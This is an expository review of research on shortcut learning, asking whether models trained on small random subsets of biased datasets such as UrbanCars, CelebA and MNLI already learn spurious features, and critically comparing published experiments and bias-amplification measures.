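# Whether a small training subset is enough for a model to learn a dataset's main shortcuts

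## Shortcuts, bias-aligned examples and what it means for a subset to suffice

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a training set but is irrelevant to the task. A model that relies on it scores well only while the feature still predicts the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Other researchers call the same thing a spurious attribute or a bias attribute. Several groups have since reported that a model trained on a small part of a biased dataset already does well on examples where the shortcut predicts the correct label, and have inferred that learning a shortcut takes far less data than learning the task. Whether that inference is right depends partly on what it means for a subset to be enough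 to learn a shortcut.

The field has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found three definitions in use, based on failure when the data change, lack of a causal link to the label, and fragility under small adversarial changes. They argue that under all three, a shortcut is easy to learn and is the wrong basis for an answer. But if ease of learning is part of the definition, the claim that shortcuts need little data is close to true by definition. It is safer to define a shortcut only as a wrong basis for an answer and to test how easily it is learned.

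Suppose a classifier must tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. In the training images, 95% of the urban cars are in alleys or at crosswalks, and 95% of the country cars are on forest or field roads. The car's body is the target feature, which defines the correct label, and the background is the shortcut. A sedan in an alley is a bias-aligned example, because guessing from the background gives the right label. A sedan on a forest road is bias-conflicting. The correlation strength, which is the share of training examples on which shortcut and label agree, is 95%.

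Nam, Cha and colleagues define this more formally in *Learning from Failure* (2020). An example is bias-aligned if an unintended decision rule (here, "go by the background") classifies it correctly, and bias-conflicting if the rule misclassifies it. They also require the shortcut to leave almost no uncertainty about the label. With two equally common labels and a correlation strength of 95%, the shortcut reduces that uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.29 bits.

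The question of subset size arose from attempts to remove shortcuts. Many such methods first train an auxiliary network, called a biased model, to rely on the shortcut. The examples it gets wrong are probably bias-conflicting, so the methods give them more weight when training a second network. But if the auxiliary network trains for long enough, it memorises the conflicting examples too and no longer gets them wrong. Hu, Tu and Sang (2023), in *Echoes*, saw this on face photographs, where the error on conflicting training examples fell close to zero. They then tried smaller training sets, because a network cannot memorise images it is not trained on.

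### Training and measurement

Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Here the loss ℓ is large when the model's output for input x_i is far from the label y_i. Every example counts equally, and the formula does not distinguish the car from the background. At a correlation strength of 95%, a rule that uses only the background is right on 19 of every 20 training examples. An epoch is one pass through the training set. The optimiser updates the model after each small batch, so an epoch on a tenth of the data contains about a tenth as many updates.

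Write acc(T) for the share of a test set T that the model labels correctly, and split the test examples into aligned and conflicting ones. Then:

$$\text{bias-aligned accuracy} = \text{acc}(T_{\text{aligned}})$$

$$\text{bias gap} = \text{acc}(T_{\text{aligned}}) - \text{acc}(T_{\text{conflicting}})$$

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{(y,\,a)}\ \text{acc}(T_{y,a})$$

In the last formula, a group is one combination of a label y and an attribute value a, such as country cars on urban backgrounds. A model that uses only the background scores 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones, a bias gap of 100 points. A model that classifies car bodies perfectly scores 100% on both, so its gap is zero.

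High average accuracy can hide very low accuracy on one group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied standard training to Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with artificial land or water backgrounds. The model's accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. On celebrity faces, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut, accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

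### The datasets

UrbanCars is a real dataset that resembles the car example but has a second shortcut. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) cut cars out of one image collection, pasted each onto a scene from another, and put an extra object to its right, either a city one (a fireplug or stop sign) or a country one (a cow or horse). The label is the type of car. The background and the extra object each match the label in 95% of the 8,000 training images, independently of each other, which determines the size of every group and gives the counts below.

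| Background | Object | Share of training set | Images in 8,000 | Expected in a random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches label | matches label | 90.25% | 7,220 | 722 |
| conflicts | matches label | 4.75% | 380 | 38 |
| matches label | conflicts | 4.75% | 380 | 38 |
| conflicts | conflicts | 0.25% | 20 | 2 |

Random sampling keeps the correlation strength roughly the same but leaves very few doubly conflicting images. About one in eight random 10% subsets would contain none of them.

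When a dataset has two shortcuts, papers calculate the "gap" for each one differently. For the background gap, Li and colleagues take accuracy weighted by the training-set frequencies and subtract accuracy on images where only the background is uncommon. Hu and colleagues measure how much accuracy drops with an uncommon background, once when the other shortcut matches the label and once when it conflicts, and average the two drops. In the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), a standard image network has a background gap of 15.3 points by the first method, while the second method gives about 37 from the same averages. Gaps from different UrbanCars papers therefore can't be compared without conversion.

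CelebA is a collection of real photographs. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, assembled about 200,000 images of ten thousand people, and a labelling company marked forty attributes on each. Hu and colleagues use smiling as the label and gender and age as the shortcuts. They produce the correlation by selection, choosing 8,000 training images so that each shortcut has a skew of 95%. A smiling young woman is aligned on both shortcuts and a smiling old man conflicts on both. (The hair-colour task of Sagawa and colleagues is a different problem on the same photographs.)

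For both CelebA and UrbanCars, Hu and colleagues test on 1,000 images, 125 for each of the eight combinations of label and two shortcuts. They count an image as bias-aligned only if both shortcuts match its label. They therefore measure bias-aligned accuracy on 250 images, and each image accounts for 0.4 percentage points.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, a dataset of 433,000 sentence pairs, of which 392,702 form the training set. Crowdworkers read one sentence, the premise, and wrote three hypotheses: one that must be true given the premise (entailment), one that must be false (contradiction) and one that could be either (neutral). The target feature is this relation between the meanings of the two sentences. A well-known shortcut is word overlap, since hypotheses that reuse the premise's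 words tend to be entailed.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the HANS test to expose that shortcut. In all 30,000 pairs, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, but in half of them the premise does not entail the hypothesis. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". The four models they trained on MNLI were nearly always right on the aligned half but mostly scored below 10% on the conflicting half, where chance is 50%. One of them, BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object.

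McCoy and colleagues also counted the pairs with complete overlap in the MNLI training set. They found 2,158 that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so 89% of them support it, but together they make up only 0.6% of the training pairs. A random subset of 2,000 pairs would contain about twelve, one or two of which would contradict the shortcut. Partial overlap is far more common. Williams and colleagues found that 30% of pairs share more than 37% of their words. If a model learns the overlap shortcut from a subset that small, it probably learns it mostly from partial overlap.

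### What "enough" can mean

The claim that a subset suffices for a shortcut may mean that the trained model can detect the shortcut attribute, that it relies on the attribute when it predicts, or that it needs less data to learn the attribute than to learn the task. Each meaning requires different evidence.

Detection means that the model's internal activations encode an attribute, such as whether a background is urban. To test for it, researchers freeze the model and train a small classifier, called a decoder, to predict the attribute from the activations. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) did this with networks trained on strings of 32 binary digits that contained two predictive features, and included decoders with a hidden layer to catch information that a linear decoder would miss. For a biased dataset, the decoder's test images must vary background and car type independently.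 Otherwise, the decoder may succeed by detecting the car type instead of the background. The test also needs a baseline, because some features are decodable before training. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, recount earlier work in which a network typically favoured whichever of two equally predictive features was easier to decode linearly before training. Only an improvement in decoding over the model's initial state therefore counts as learning from the subset.

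A model relies on a shortcut if its predictions depend on it, so the clearest evidence comes from changing only the shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports such swaps on UrbanCars. Swapping the background changed 22.9% of the standard model's predictions, and swapping the object changed 18.0%. These rates look modest for a model with a worst-group accuracy of 20.0%, perhaps because each swap leaves the other shortcut in place.

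*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) applied the same idea to MNLI by appending a number code to the hypothesis. The code indicated the correct label in one test set and a wrong label in the other. The two test sets were otherwise the same, so a difference in accuracy has to come from the code. An ordinary accuracy gap between bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples is weaker evidence of shortcut use, because the conflicting examples may also be harder for other reasons.

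Some use of a shortcut can be correct. Hermann and colleagues built synthetic data with two correlated, imperfect features, for which the statistically optimal classifier uses both. They score a model's reliance on the shortcut as its agreement with a shortcut-only rule minus its agreement with a target-only rule, over a grid of 900 inputs that covers all combinations of the two features. They then subtract the optimal classifier's score to get the model's excess reliance.

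The claim about data is that the shortcut has a lower sample complexity than the target feature, or N_s(τ) < N_t(τ). Here N_s(τ) is the smallest number of training examples a given method needs to reach accuracy τ when only the shortcut predicts the label, and N_t(τ) is the number it needs when only the target feature does. Checking this requires training on each feature separately, across a range of training set sizes.

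A model's reliance on a shortcut does not show that a small subset is enough to learn it. Nam and colleagues trained a network to recognise digits whose colour matched the digit 99% of the time. It classified 50.34% of an unbiased test set correctly, against 96.41% after training on unbiased data. When the network was trained to recognise colour instead, with the digit as the correlated attribute, it scored 99.97% after biased training and 100% after unbiased training. They conclude that a correlated attribute does harm only when it is easier to learn than the target. But the comparison did not vary the size of the training set, so "easier" might mean needing fewer examples, fewer updates or something else.

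Description length comes closer to measuring what the claim requires. The learner receives the labels in blocks, and the score is the total number of bits needed to transmit each block given what it has learned from the earlier ones. As *What they do when in doubt* (2020) explains, a learner that finds a regularity from few examples gets a low total. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports separate description lengths for the shortcut and the target in ten text tasks, using versions of the language model GPT-2. The shortcut had the shorter description length in five tasks and the target in the other five, with ratios from 0.19 to 5.64. The researchers chose these pairings, so the even split can't be generalized to natural datasets, but it shows that a shortcut need not be the easier feature to extract. Marty, Elmoznino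 and colleagues (2026) base a theory on the same kind of quantity in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. In their theory, a learner adopts a more complex feature only once the dataset is large enough for the bits saved on labels to outweigh the extra bits needed to describe the feature.

Utama and colleagues, and later Hu and colleagues, think a small random subset is enough for a model to learn a dataset's main shortcuts. A rival view is that very small subsets weaken shortcut learning. This view draws on research into how models exaggerate the biases in their training data, such as *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022). The third view is that a few particular training examples matter more than the size of the subset.

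## The view that a small random subset is enough

The argument for this view is that a random sample keeps roughly the correlation strength of the whole dataset. If 95% of examples are aligned, meaning that the shortcut matches the correct label, then even a subset of a few hundred contains very few examples that could correct the model. *Mitigating Bias in Dataset Distillation* (2024) gives an extreme case, in which ten images per class are picked from a set that is 95% aligned. For any one class, the chance that all ten are aligned is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. If the shortcut is also a simple pattern, such as a colour or a repeated word, and the task needs something more complicated, the model should learn the shortcut while it is still bad at the task.

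The claim developed in language research in 2019 and 2020, and Hu and colleagues applied it to images in 2023. Those early experiments were small and left many questions unanswered. The best later replication, from 2025, supports the claim for some shortcuts but not all.

### Surface patterns in text

In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why BERT did so well on SWAG, a test in which a model reads a video caption and picks the next event from four options. BERT scored 86.7%, against 88% for humans. The best earlier model had needed the whole training set to reach 59%. BERT exceeded 59% with 64 examples, but needed more than 16,000 to come close to human accuracy.

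To find out what the model had learned, they removed information from the questions and trained it again. Accuracy was 74.8% with only the four endings and no caption, and 60.4% when the words of each ending were also shuffled. Guessing gives 25%. They concluded that BERT operates as a "rapid surface learner", which mostly picks up patterns peculiar to the dataset.

The learning curve is weaker evidence for this view than it may seem. The tests with missing captions and shuffled words compare against a fully trained model, so they don't show that the first 64 examples taught surface patterns in particular. And if BERT still relied on surface patterns after full training, some of its improvement between 64 and 16,000 examples probably came from learning more of them. In that case, BERT would have learned the strongest cues from the first few examples and weaker ones from thousands more.

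Utama and colleagues predicted that if BERT's fast early gains come from surface patterns, a BERT model that has seen little data should do well where those patterns give the right label and badly elsewhere. To test this, they added their number code (0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral) to 30% of the MNLI training pairs. The code matched the label in a share m of the coded pairs, with m set to 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in separate runs. They then fine-tuned BERT (trained the pretrained model further) on all of MNLI and tracked its accuracy on the two coded test sets.

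Early in training, the model scored 100% on the test set with correct codes and almost 0% on the one with wrong codes, which is strong evidence that it was using the shortcut. The pattern appeared in all four settings and was strongest at m = 0.9. Even at m = 0.6, where only 18% of the training pairs carry a correct code and 12% carry a wrong one, the codes dominated the model's early predictions.

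However, a digit attached to a sentence is an easier cue than most cues in natural text. The experiment also tracked models as they trained on the whole dataset and did not train any on a small subset. Utama and colleagues report the effect within the first 10,000 training steps, but this is a loose bound, since 10,000 steps would cover 320,000 pairs at 32 pairs per step (a common setting for BERT).

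### Two thousand sentence pairs

For their debiasing method, Utama and colleagues trained models on small subsets of MNLI, using its natural text. They call the result a shallow model, although it is a full-size BERT with limited training. They tried 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 examples, each for one to five epochs. They wanted a model that classified 60% to 70% of the remaining training pairs correctly and gave more than 90% of its answers a probability above 0.9.

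For MNLI they settled on 2,000 pairs, or 0.5% of the training set, and three epochs. For Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, they used 500 of 362,000 pairs, or 0.14%, and four epochs. They repeated epochs because the model had to be confident in its answers. After a single pass over 5,000 MNLI pairs, it gave most of its answers a probability of about 0.4, barely above the one third expected from random guessing among three labels.

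These sizes do not measure how much data a shortcut needs. BERT trained on all of MNLI reaches 84.5% accuracy, so the accuracy rule is designed to select a model that has learned only part of what it could from the data. For MNLI, the chosen size was also the largest in the search, and a larger subset might have met both conditions too. In the view's favour, the selection used only the training data and no information about any particular shortcut. If the selected models turn out to rely on shortcuts, the rule did not directly select for that reliance.

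Utama and colleagues checked this with ten shallow models for MNLI. Each had its own random seed, which changed both the sample of training pairs and the starting weights of the output layer. They split MNLI's development set, which is separate from the training pairs, according to what two crude models could solve, because natural text does not come with two matching test sets. One used only word overlap, and the other used only the hypothesis, where words such as "never" and "nobody" often go with the contradiction label.

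| Crude model used for the split | Shallow models' accuracy on pairs it solves | Their accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 79–85% | 56–59% |
| Hypothesis only | 72–77% | 48–50% |

Overall accuracy was between 61% and 65%. The lowest score on the solvable pairs was still 20 points above the highest score on the rest for word overlap, and 22 points above it for the hypothesis. This is the best early evidence for the view, because it covers two natural shortcuts and repeats the sampling. However, the models scored well above the 33% expected from guessing on the other pairs, so they had learned something besides the cue in question.

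One run failed and stayed at 33% accuracy. Utama and colleagues suggest that its sample may have contained too few biased examples. That seems unlikely for a common cue, because if half of all pairs contain the cue, the share in a random sample of 2,000 typically varies by only about one percentage point. Fine-tuning BERT was known to be unstable, so a failed optimisation is the simpler explanation. They could recognise the bad run by its accuracy and discard it.

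Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) adopted this method in *IBADR*, but replaced BERT with GPT2-large. They trained shallow models on 2,000 pairs from MNLI, 2,000 from SNLI (an older dataset of the same kind) and 500 from FEVER, where the task is to check a claim against a piece of evidence. They took the claim about small subsets from Utama and colleagues without testing it, but they did notice that their shallow models tended to give low confidence to the correct label when the premise was the hypothesis with a "not" inserted. A model that relies on word overlap would make this mistake, since the two sentences share nearly all their words but contradict each other.

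### Three words per example

A text result from 2025 looks much stronger than these. In *DBR* (2025), Li, Tang and colleagues trained what they call a bias-only model, a small network with a hidden layer of 100 units. It received only three words from each example, with everything else removed. They trained it for one epoch on random samples of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 examples and tested it on 10,000 others from the same training set. They report one sample size for each dataset:

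| Dataset | Training examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2,000 | 97.25% |
| FEVER | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The MNLI figure is nearly 13 points above BERT's accuracy on new pairs, even though BERT trains on the entire dataset and reads both sentences in full. Three words can't normally carry more information about the label than the sentences they come from, so it is hard to take the figure at face value as evidence that 2,000 examples and three words from each are enough to label MNLI almost perfectly.

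The way Li, Tang and colleagues chose the words probably explains the result. They first trained a full BERT model on the whole training set for 12 epochs. They then used integrated gradients, which scores each word by its contribution to the model's output for a given label, and kept the three highest-scoring words. They computed these scores for the correct label, and the model had already trained on the same examples, including those later used as the test. The chosen words can therefore reveal the label. For a contradiction, the method picks the words that most affect the model's probability of "contradiction", and the small network only has to recognise what kind of words they are.

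The selected words fit this account. Those most strongly associated with contradiction are "not", "no" and "never", which are known shortcuts. The words most strongly associated with entailment are "the", "and" and "can", which mean little by themselves. Training was also short, at about 111 updates for one pass over 2,000 examples in batches of 18.

The DBR result therefore supports the narrower claim that a model needs few examples to connect cue words with labels once something else has isolated the words. Finding those words took the whole dataset. Testing the broader view would require selecting the words with a model trained on the same 2,000 examples, without using the test labels, and measuring how far accuracy falls.

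### Subsets of CelebA and UrbanCars

Hu and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing the claim as people usually state it. They trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on 100%, 50%, 20% and 10% of each dataset's 8,000 training images. Each model had 100 epochs of standard training, in batches of 256 images. They measured bias-aligned accuracy, which they take to reflect how well the model has learned the biased features. The counts in brackets are calculated from the 250 aligned test images.

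| Share of training set | Training images | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8,000 | 98.4% (246) | 92.4% (231) |
| 50% | 4,000 | 99.2% (248) | 86.0% (215) |
| 20% | 1,600 | 94.4% (236) | 85.2% (213) |
| 10% | 800 | 94.0% (235) | 80.0% (200) |

The bracketed changes in the paper are relative changes, not percentage points. For example, the "-13.4%" for UrbanCars at the smallest size is a fall of 12.4 points. The "+1.0%" for CelebA at half size should be +0.8%, and the change comes from two images.

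Hu and colleagues conclude that part of the biased data is sufficient for learning the biased features, because accuracy falls far less than the amount of data. This describes CelebA well. Guessing between two labels gives 50% accuracy. The model trained on the full dataset scored 48.4 points above that, and the model trained on a tenth of it scored 44.0 points above, or 91% as much. For UrbanCars, the margins were 42.4 and 30.0 points, or 71%. Whether 71% counts as "sufficient" depends on what the model is for. With the smaller UrbanCars training set, the number of aligned test images the model got wrong rose from 19 to 50.

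Small differences in the table mean little. The paper describes all its results as averages of three trials, but every figure in the table corresponds to a whole number of images out of 250. An average of three trials would come out that way only about a third of the time, and the chance of all eight figures doing so is roughly 1 in 6,500, so the table probably reports single runs. Elsewhere in the paper, the same standard training on the full UrbanCars set gives 93.5% instead of 92.4%. With 250 test images, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 2.5 points from sampling alone. The fall from 92.4% to 80.0% is too large to be explained by noise, but the drop from 86.0% to 85.2% could easily be noise.

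Two limitations of the experiment matter more than the noise. First, Hu and colleagues did not report the subsets' accuracy on conflicting images, and a model can get aligned images right by using either the target feature or the shortcut. Second, they kept the number of epochs constant, so models trained on fewer images also received fewer updates. Some of the drop on UrbanCars may therefore come from shorter training rather than fewer images, in which case their result would underestimate what a model can learn from 800 images.

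### A repetition with fixed updates

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) closed both gaps in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, although they had a different purpose. They studied coreset selection, the search for a small part of a training set that trains a model nearly as well as the whole, and used random subsets as a baseline. They used ten datasets with known shortcuts and drew equal numbers from each class as far as the data allowed. They kept the number of updates constant by training for more epochs on smaller subsets, so a 5% subset of UrbanCars went through 2,000 epochs instead of 100. They reported both worst-group and average accuracy.

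The table gives some of their results for random subsets, with average accuracy before the slash and worst-group accuracy after it. They trained separate models on versions of UrbanCars with both shortcuts, with only the background shortcut and with only the extra-object shortcut.

| Dataset and shortcut | 60% | 40% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars, both | 97.2 / 22.4 | 96.4 / 16.8 | 95.7 / 8.8 | 95.1 / 6.4 |
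| UrbanCars, background | 88.7 / 48.8 | 90.2 / 44.8 | 88.8 / 32.4 | 89.3 / 21.6 |
| UrbanCars, object | 87.5 / 49.2 | 86.8 / 52.0 | 75.4 / 48.8 | 75.5 / 44.4 |
| Waterbirds, background | 97.3 / 67.3 | 96.6 / 58.2 | 95.3 / 40.5 | 95.3 / 44.7 |
| Coloured digits, colour | 99.5 / 78.9 | 99.8 / 62.0 | 99.4 / 24.8 | 99.2 / 0.0 |
| MNLI, negation words | 80.1 / 58.0 | 78.8 / 60.5 | 73.6 / 58.4 | 69.4 / 32.5 |

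The row for UrbanCars with both shortcuts is the best single piece of evidence for the view. The average in this table weights each group by its share of the original training set, so 90.25% of the weight falls on images where both shortcuts match the label. That allows a lower bound on bias-aligned accuracy. Suppose the model trained on 5% of the data had classified every other image correctly. Those images would contribute 9.75 points to the average, and the aligned ones would have to supply the remaining 85.35:

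$$\text{bias-aligned accuracy} \ \ge\ \frac{95.1 - 9.75}{0.9025} \approx 94.6\%$$

With 400 training images, the model correctly classified at least 94.6% of aligned images but only 6.4% of images in its worst group. A model that had learned to recognise the cars could not have scored so low on that group. In this case, a small random subset was enough for the model to learn the shortcuts and rely on them.

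The same calculation for the 10% subset gives at least 95.2%, compared with the 80.0% that Hu and colleagues measured with the same number of images. Dharmasiri and colleagues used a larger network, ResNet-50, pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, and did not reduce the number of updates. Either the network or the number of updates could explain the difference. Either way, 800 images contained enough information about the shortcuts for a much higher score than the 2023 experiment found.

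On Waterbirds and the coloured digits, average accuracy hardly moves while worst-group accuracy drops sharply. Part of the drop may come from losing a few rare examples, since the smallest group of coloured digits has only 13 training images and a random 5% would often contain none. On MNLI, by contrast, worst-group accuracy holds steady down to 10% of the data and then falls to 32.5%, about the level of guessing, while average accuracy declines along the way. The 5% subset still has about 10,000 pairs, five times as many as Utama and colleagues used.

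The individual numbers need some caution because the tables give no error ranges and some series fluctuate. On CelebA, with hair colour as the label, worst-group accuracy falls from 73.3% to 58.9%, rises to 75.6%, then falls to 47.2% as the subset shrinks. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, average accuracy falls from 90.1% to 77.3% between the largest and smallest of these subsets, while worst-group accuracy falls only from 72.4% to 66.6%. Less data seems to make the CivilComments model worse in general without making it much more dependent on the known shortcut.

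The clearest exception is in UrbanCars itself. When the background is the only shortcut, average accuracy is as high with 400 images as with 4,800. When the extra object is the only shortcut, average accuracy is 12 points lower with 400. In that version 95% of the weight falls on aligned images, so the same kind of bound applies, and worst-group accuracy also gives an upper limit. Bias-aligned accuracy was at least 86.8% with 4,800 images and at most 77.1% with 400. Both shortcuts match the label equally often, so correlation strength cannot explain the difference. The object is one small item beside the car and can be any of several things, whereas the background fills most of the picture. A network plausibly needs more examples to learn the object, though Dharmasiri and colleagues did not test this.

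*Mitigating Bias in Dataset Distillation* reports a similar contrast between shortcuts. Dataset distillation compresses a training set into a few synthetic images per class. It amplified the bias when the shortcut was colour and suppressed it when the shortcut was image corruption such as noise or blur. The paper attributes the suppression to distillation blending many images together, which cancels out the noise. This would not happen in a random subset of the original images, so the result is weaker evidence than the UrbanCars comparison. There, the same network was trained on 400 unblended images each time. It learned one shortcut about as well as it did from 4,800 images but lost at least nine points on the other.

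## The view that very small subsets weaken shortcut learning

A network can't learn a shortcut from no data, so below some size a subset must be too small for a network to learn one. It is unclear whether the subsets researchers use are that small. The main evidence that they are comes from *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, in which Hall and colleagues trained networks on 10% to 100% of an image dataset. Networks trained on the smallest subsets exaggerated the bias in the data less than those trained on medium-sized ones.

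### An experiment on subset size

Hall and colleagues used CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes. They labeled a random half of the classes positive and the rest negative, so the network had to learn an arbitrary list of 50 classes. The shortcut was image inversion, which makes a photograph look like a film negative. They inverted positive images with probability 1/2 − ε and negative images with probability 1/2 + ε, so the rule "inverted means negative" is right for a share 1/2 + ε of the images. This share is the correlation strength, and it ranged from 70% to 90% in these runs (ε between 0.2 and 0.4).

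Inversion is easy to recognise. A network trained to detect it was right on 96% of CIFAR-100 test images. In other experiments, Hall and colleagues found that networks exaggerate a bias mainly when the shortcut is easier to recognise than the class.

Hall and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 for 500 epochs on the full dataset and for 500/p epochs on a share p of it, so a subset of 5,000 images got 5,000 epochs. Every network therefore received about 195,000 updates. They repeated the experiment with 20 random divisions of the classes and reported 95% confidence intervals. This matters because random seeds seem to affect fairness measures more than they affect accuracy, as Wang and Russakovsky (2021) point out in *Directional Bias Amplification*.

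The learning-rate schedule may weaken the control over training. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, normally dropped after epochs 250 and 375. Hall and colleagues write that they changed only the number of epochs. If the drops stayed at the same epochs, networks with 10% of the data went through both in the first 7.5% of their training, while networks with all the data reached the second drop after 75%.

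Accuracy rose steadily with the amount of data. Bias amplification, which measures how far the predictions exaggerate the bias, was highest at an intermediate training set size and fell on both sides of it. The fall at large sizes didn't surprise Hall and colleagues, because more examples let a network model the data more accurately, but the fall at small sizes did. They surmise that a network trained on few images overfits. It learns accidental patterns in its sample instead of real ones, such as the link between inversion and label, and so can't exaggerate the bias.

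This explanation is a conjecture. Smaller training sets made the networks more overconfident, which is consistent with overfitting but doesn't show that the networks had stopped using inversion. Training a network to recognise inversion from the same 5,000 images would test the explanation directly. If it did nearly as well as with 50,000, a failure to detect the shortcut could not explain the fall.

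### What bias amplification measures

Zhao and colleagues introduced a measure of bias amplification in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017). They found that a model trained on everyday photographs strengthened the associations between objects and gender by 0.036 on average. Hall and colleagues used a later version by Wang and Russakovsky, which separates the influence of the attribute on the predicted label from the influence of the label on the predicted attribute. With two groups g (inverted and not inverted) and two labels, it comes to

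$$\text{BiasAmp} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\Big[P(\hat y = m_g \mid g) - P(y = m_g \mid g)\Big]$$

where y is the true label, ŷ is the predicted label and m_g is the label that the bias favours in group g.

Suppose the correlation strength is 80%, so that 80 of every 100 non-inverted test images are positive and 80 of every 100 inverted ones are negative. If the model labels 90 of the non-inverted images positive and 90 of the inverted ones negative, its amplification is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A perfect classifier scores 0, because its predictions are as skewed as the labels. A model that always detects inversion and predicts from inversion alone scores 0.20.

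The measure can also be written in terms of accuracy. Let s be the correlation strength, a the accuracy on aligned images and c the accuracy on conflicting ones. If the two labels are equally common, then

$$\text{BiasAmp} = (1-s)(1-c) - s(1-a)$$

The first term is the share of test images that are conflicting and misclassified, and the second is the share that are aligned and misclassified. Mistakes on aligned images therefore lower the score. A network that gets worse at everything can lose amplification even while the gap between aligned and conflicting images widens, as these invented numbers for s = 80% show:

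| | Larger subset | Smaller subset |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on aligned images | 95% | 85% |
| Accuracy on conflicting images | 60% | 40% |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 76% |
| Bias gap | 35 points | 45 points |
| Bias amplification | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Overall accuracy and amplification fall with the smaller subset, as they did at the small subset sizes in the experiment, but the bias gap grows by 10 points. We therefore can't tell from the published curves whether the networks relied less on inversion or made more mistakes of every kind.

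This problem arises with real models too. When Dharmasiri and colleagues trained a model on 400 UrbanCars images with the background as the only shortcut, it misclassified 10.7% of images on average and got only 21.6% right in its worst group. Conflicting images have 5% of the weight in that average, so they account for at most 3.9 points of the error, and aligned images account for at least 6.8. The amplification is therefore at most −0.029, which would normally mean that the model dampens the bias, even though its accuracy on the worst group was far below the 50% expected from guessing.

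Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, warn against confusing prediction errors with bias in this way. Before comparing labels with predictions, they randomly flip true labels until the labels are as inaccurate as the predictions. In the invented example, this lowers the skew of the labels from 80% to 72.8% for the larger subset and 65.6% for the smaller one. The skew of the predictions is 84% for the larger subset and 80% for the smaller one, so amplification becomes 0.112 and 0.144, and the smaller subset now has the higher score. Hall and colleagues did not make this correction. It could change their curve most at the smallest subsets, which matter most for this view, because models trained on those subsets had the lowest accuracy.

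### A peak in theory

Shortcut learning can be analyzed exactly in linear regression. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, measure shortcut reliance by replacing the target feature with an unrelated one, such as replacing a boat with a truck while keeping the blue background. If the model's output still varies with the original label, "boat", the background must be responsible. Their measure C is the covariance between that output and the original label.

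They derive C for regression with a penalty on large weights. In the simplest case, the target feature and the shortcut vary equally and have correlation α, and their formula reduces to

$$C = \frac{\alpha^2\,\tau}{(1+\tau)^2-\alpha^2}$$

Here τ is an effective penalty, which grows as the training set shrinks. C is zero when τ is zero, peaks at τ = √(1 − α²) and then falls. Reliance measured this way can therefore be highest at an intermediate amount of data, much like amplification in the CIFAR-100 experiment.

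But the same formula also gives the weight on the shortcut divided by the weight on the target feature:

$$\frac{w_{\text{shortcut}}}{w_{\text{target}}} = \frac{\alpha\,\tau}{1+\tau-\alpha^2}$$

This ratio keeps rising as the data shrink. At a correlation strength of 80%, α is 0.6 and C peaks at 0.10 when τ = 0.8. By τ = 2, C has fallen to 0.083, but the ratio has risen from 0.33 to 0.45. With less data, all the weights shrink, but the weight on the target feature shrinks faster. If the sign of the output decides the label, shrinking both weights by the same factor doesn't change the predicted label, so the ratio matters more than C.

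The ratio describes average weights and leaves out random errors in the fit, which grow as the data shrink and would eventually obscure both features. A deep network may also behave differently. Still, the linear case shows that an absolute measure of reliance can peak even as relative reliance on the shortcut grows.

Bias amplification can peak even without a shortcut. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a different quantity than Hall and colleagues did. It is the difference in test error between two groups when one model serves both, divided by the difference when each group has its own model. In the paper's linear theory, this ratio peaks for large models when the number of training examples is close to the number of features, even with equally large groups and no spurious correlation. Although the quantities differ, this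 is a reason to interpret the shape of Hall and colleagues' curve cautiously.

### Why the two findings can both hold

Even the smallest CIFAR-100 subset is much larger than the "small" subsets of the previous section. It has 5,000 images, more than the entire Waterbirds training set and over twelve times the 400 UrbanCars images. It also has many more counterexamples, with between 500 and 1,500 images that conflict with the shortcut at correlation strengths of 70% to 90%, compared with about 20 in 400 UrbanCars images with one shortcut at 95%.

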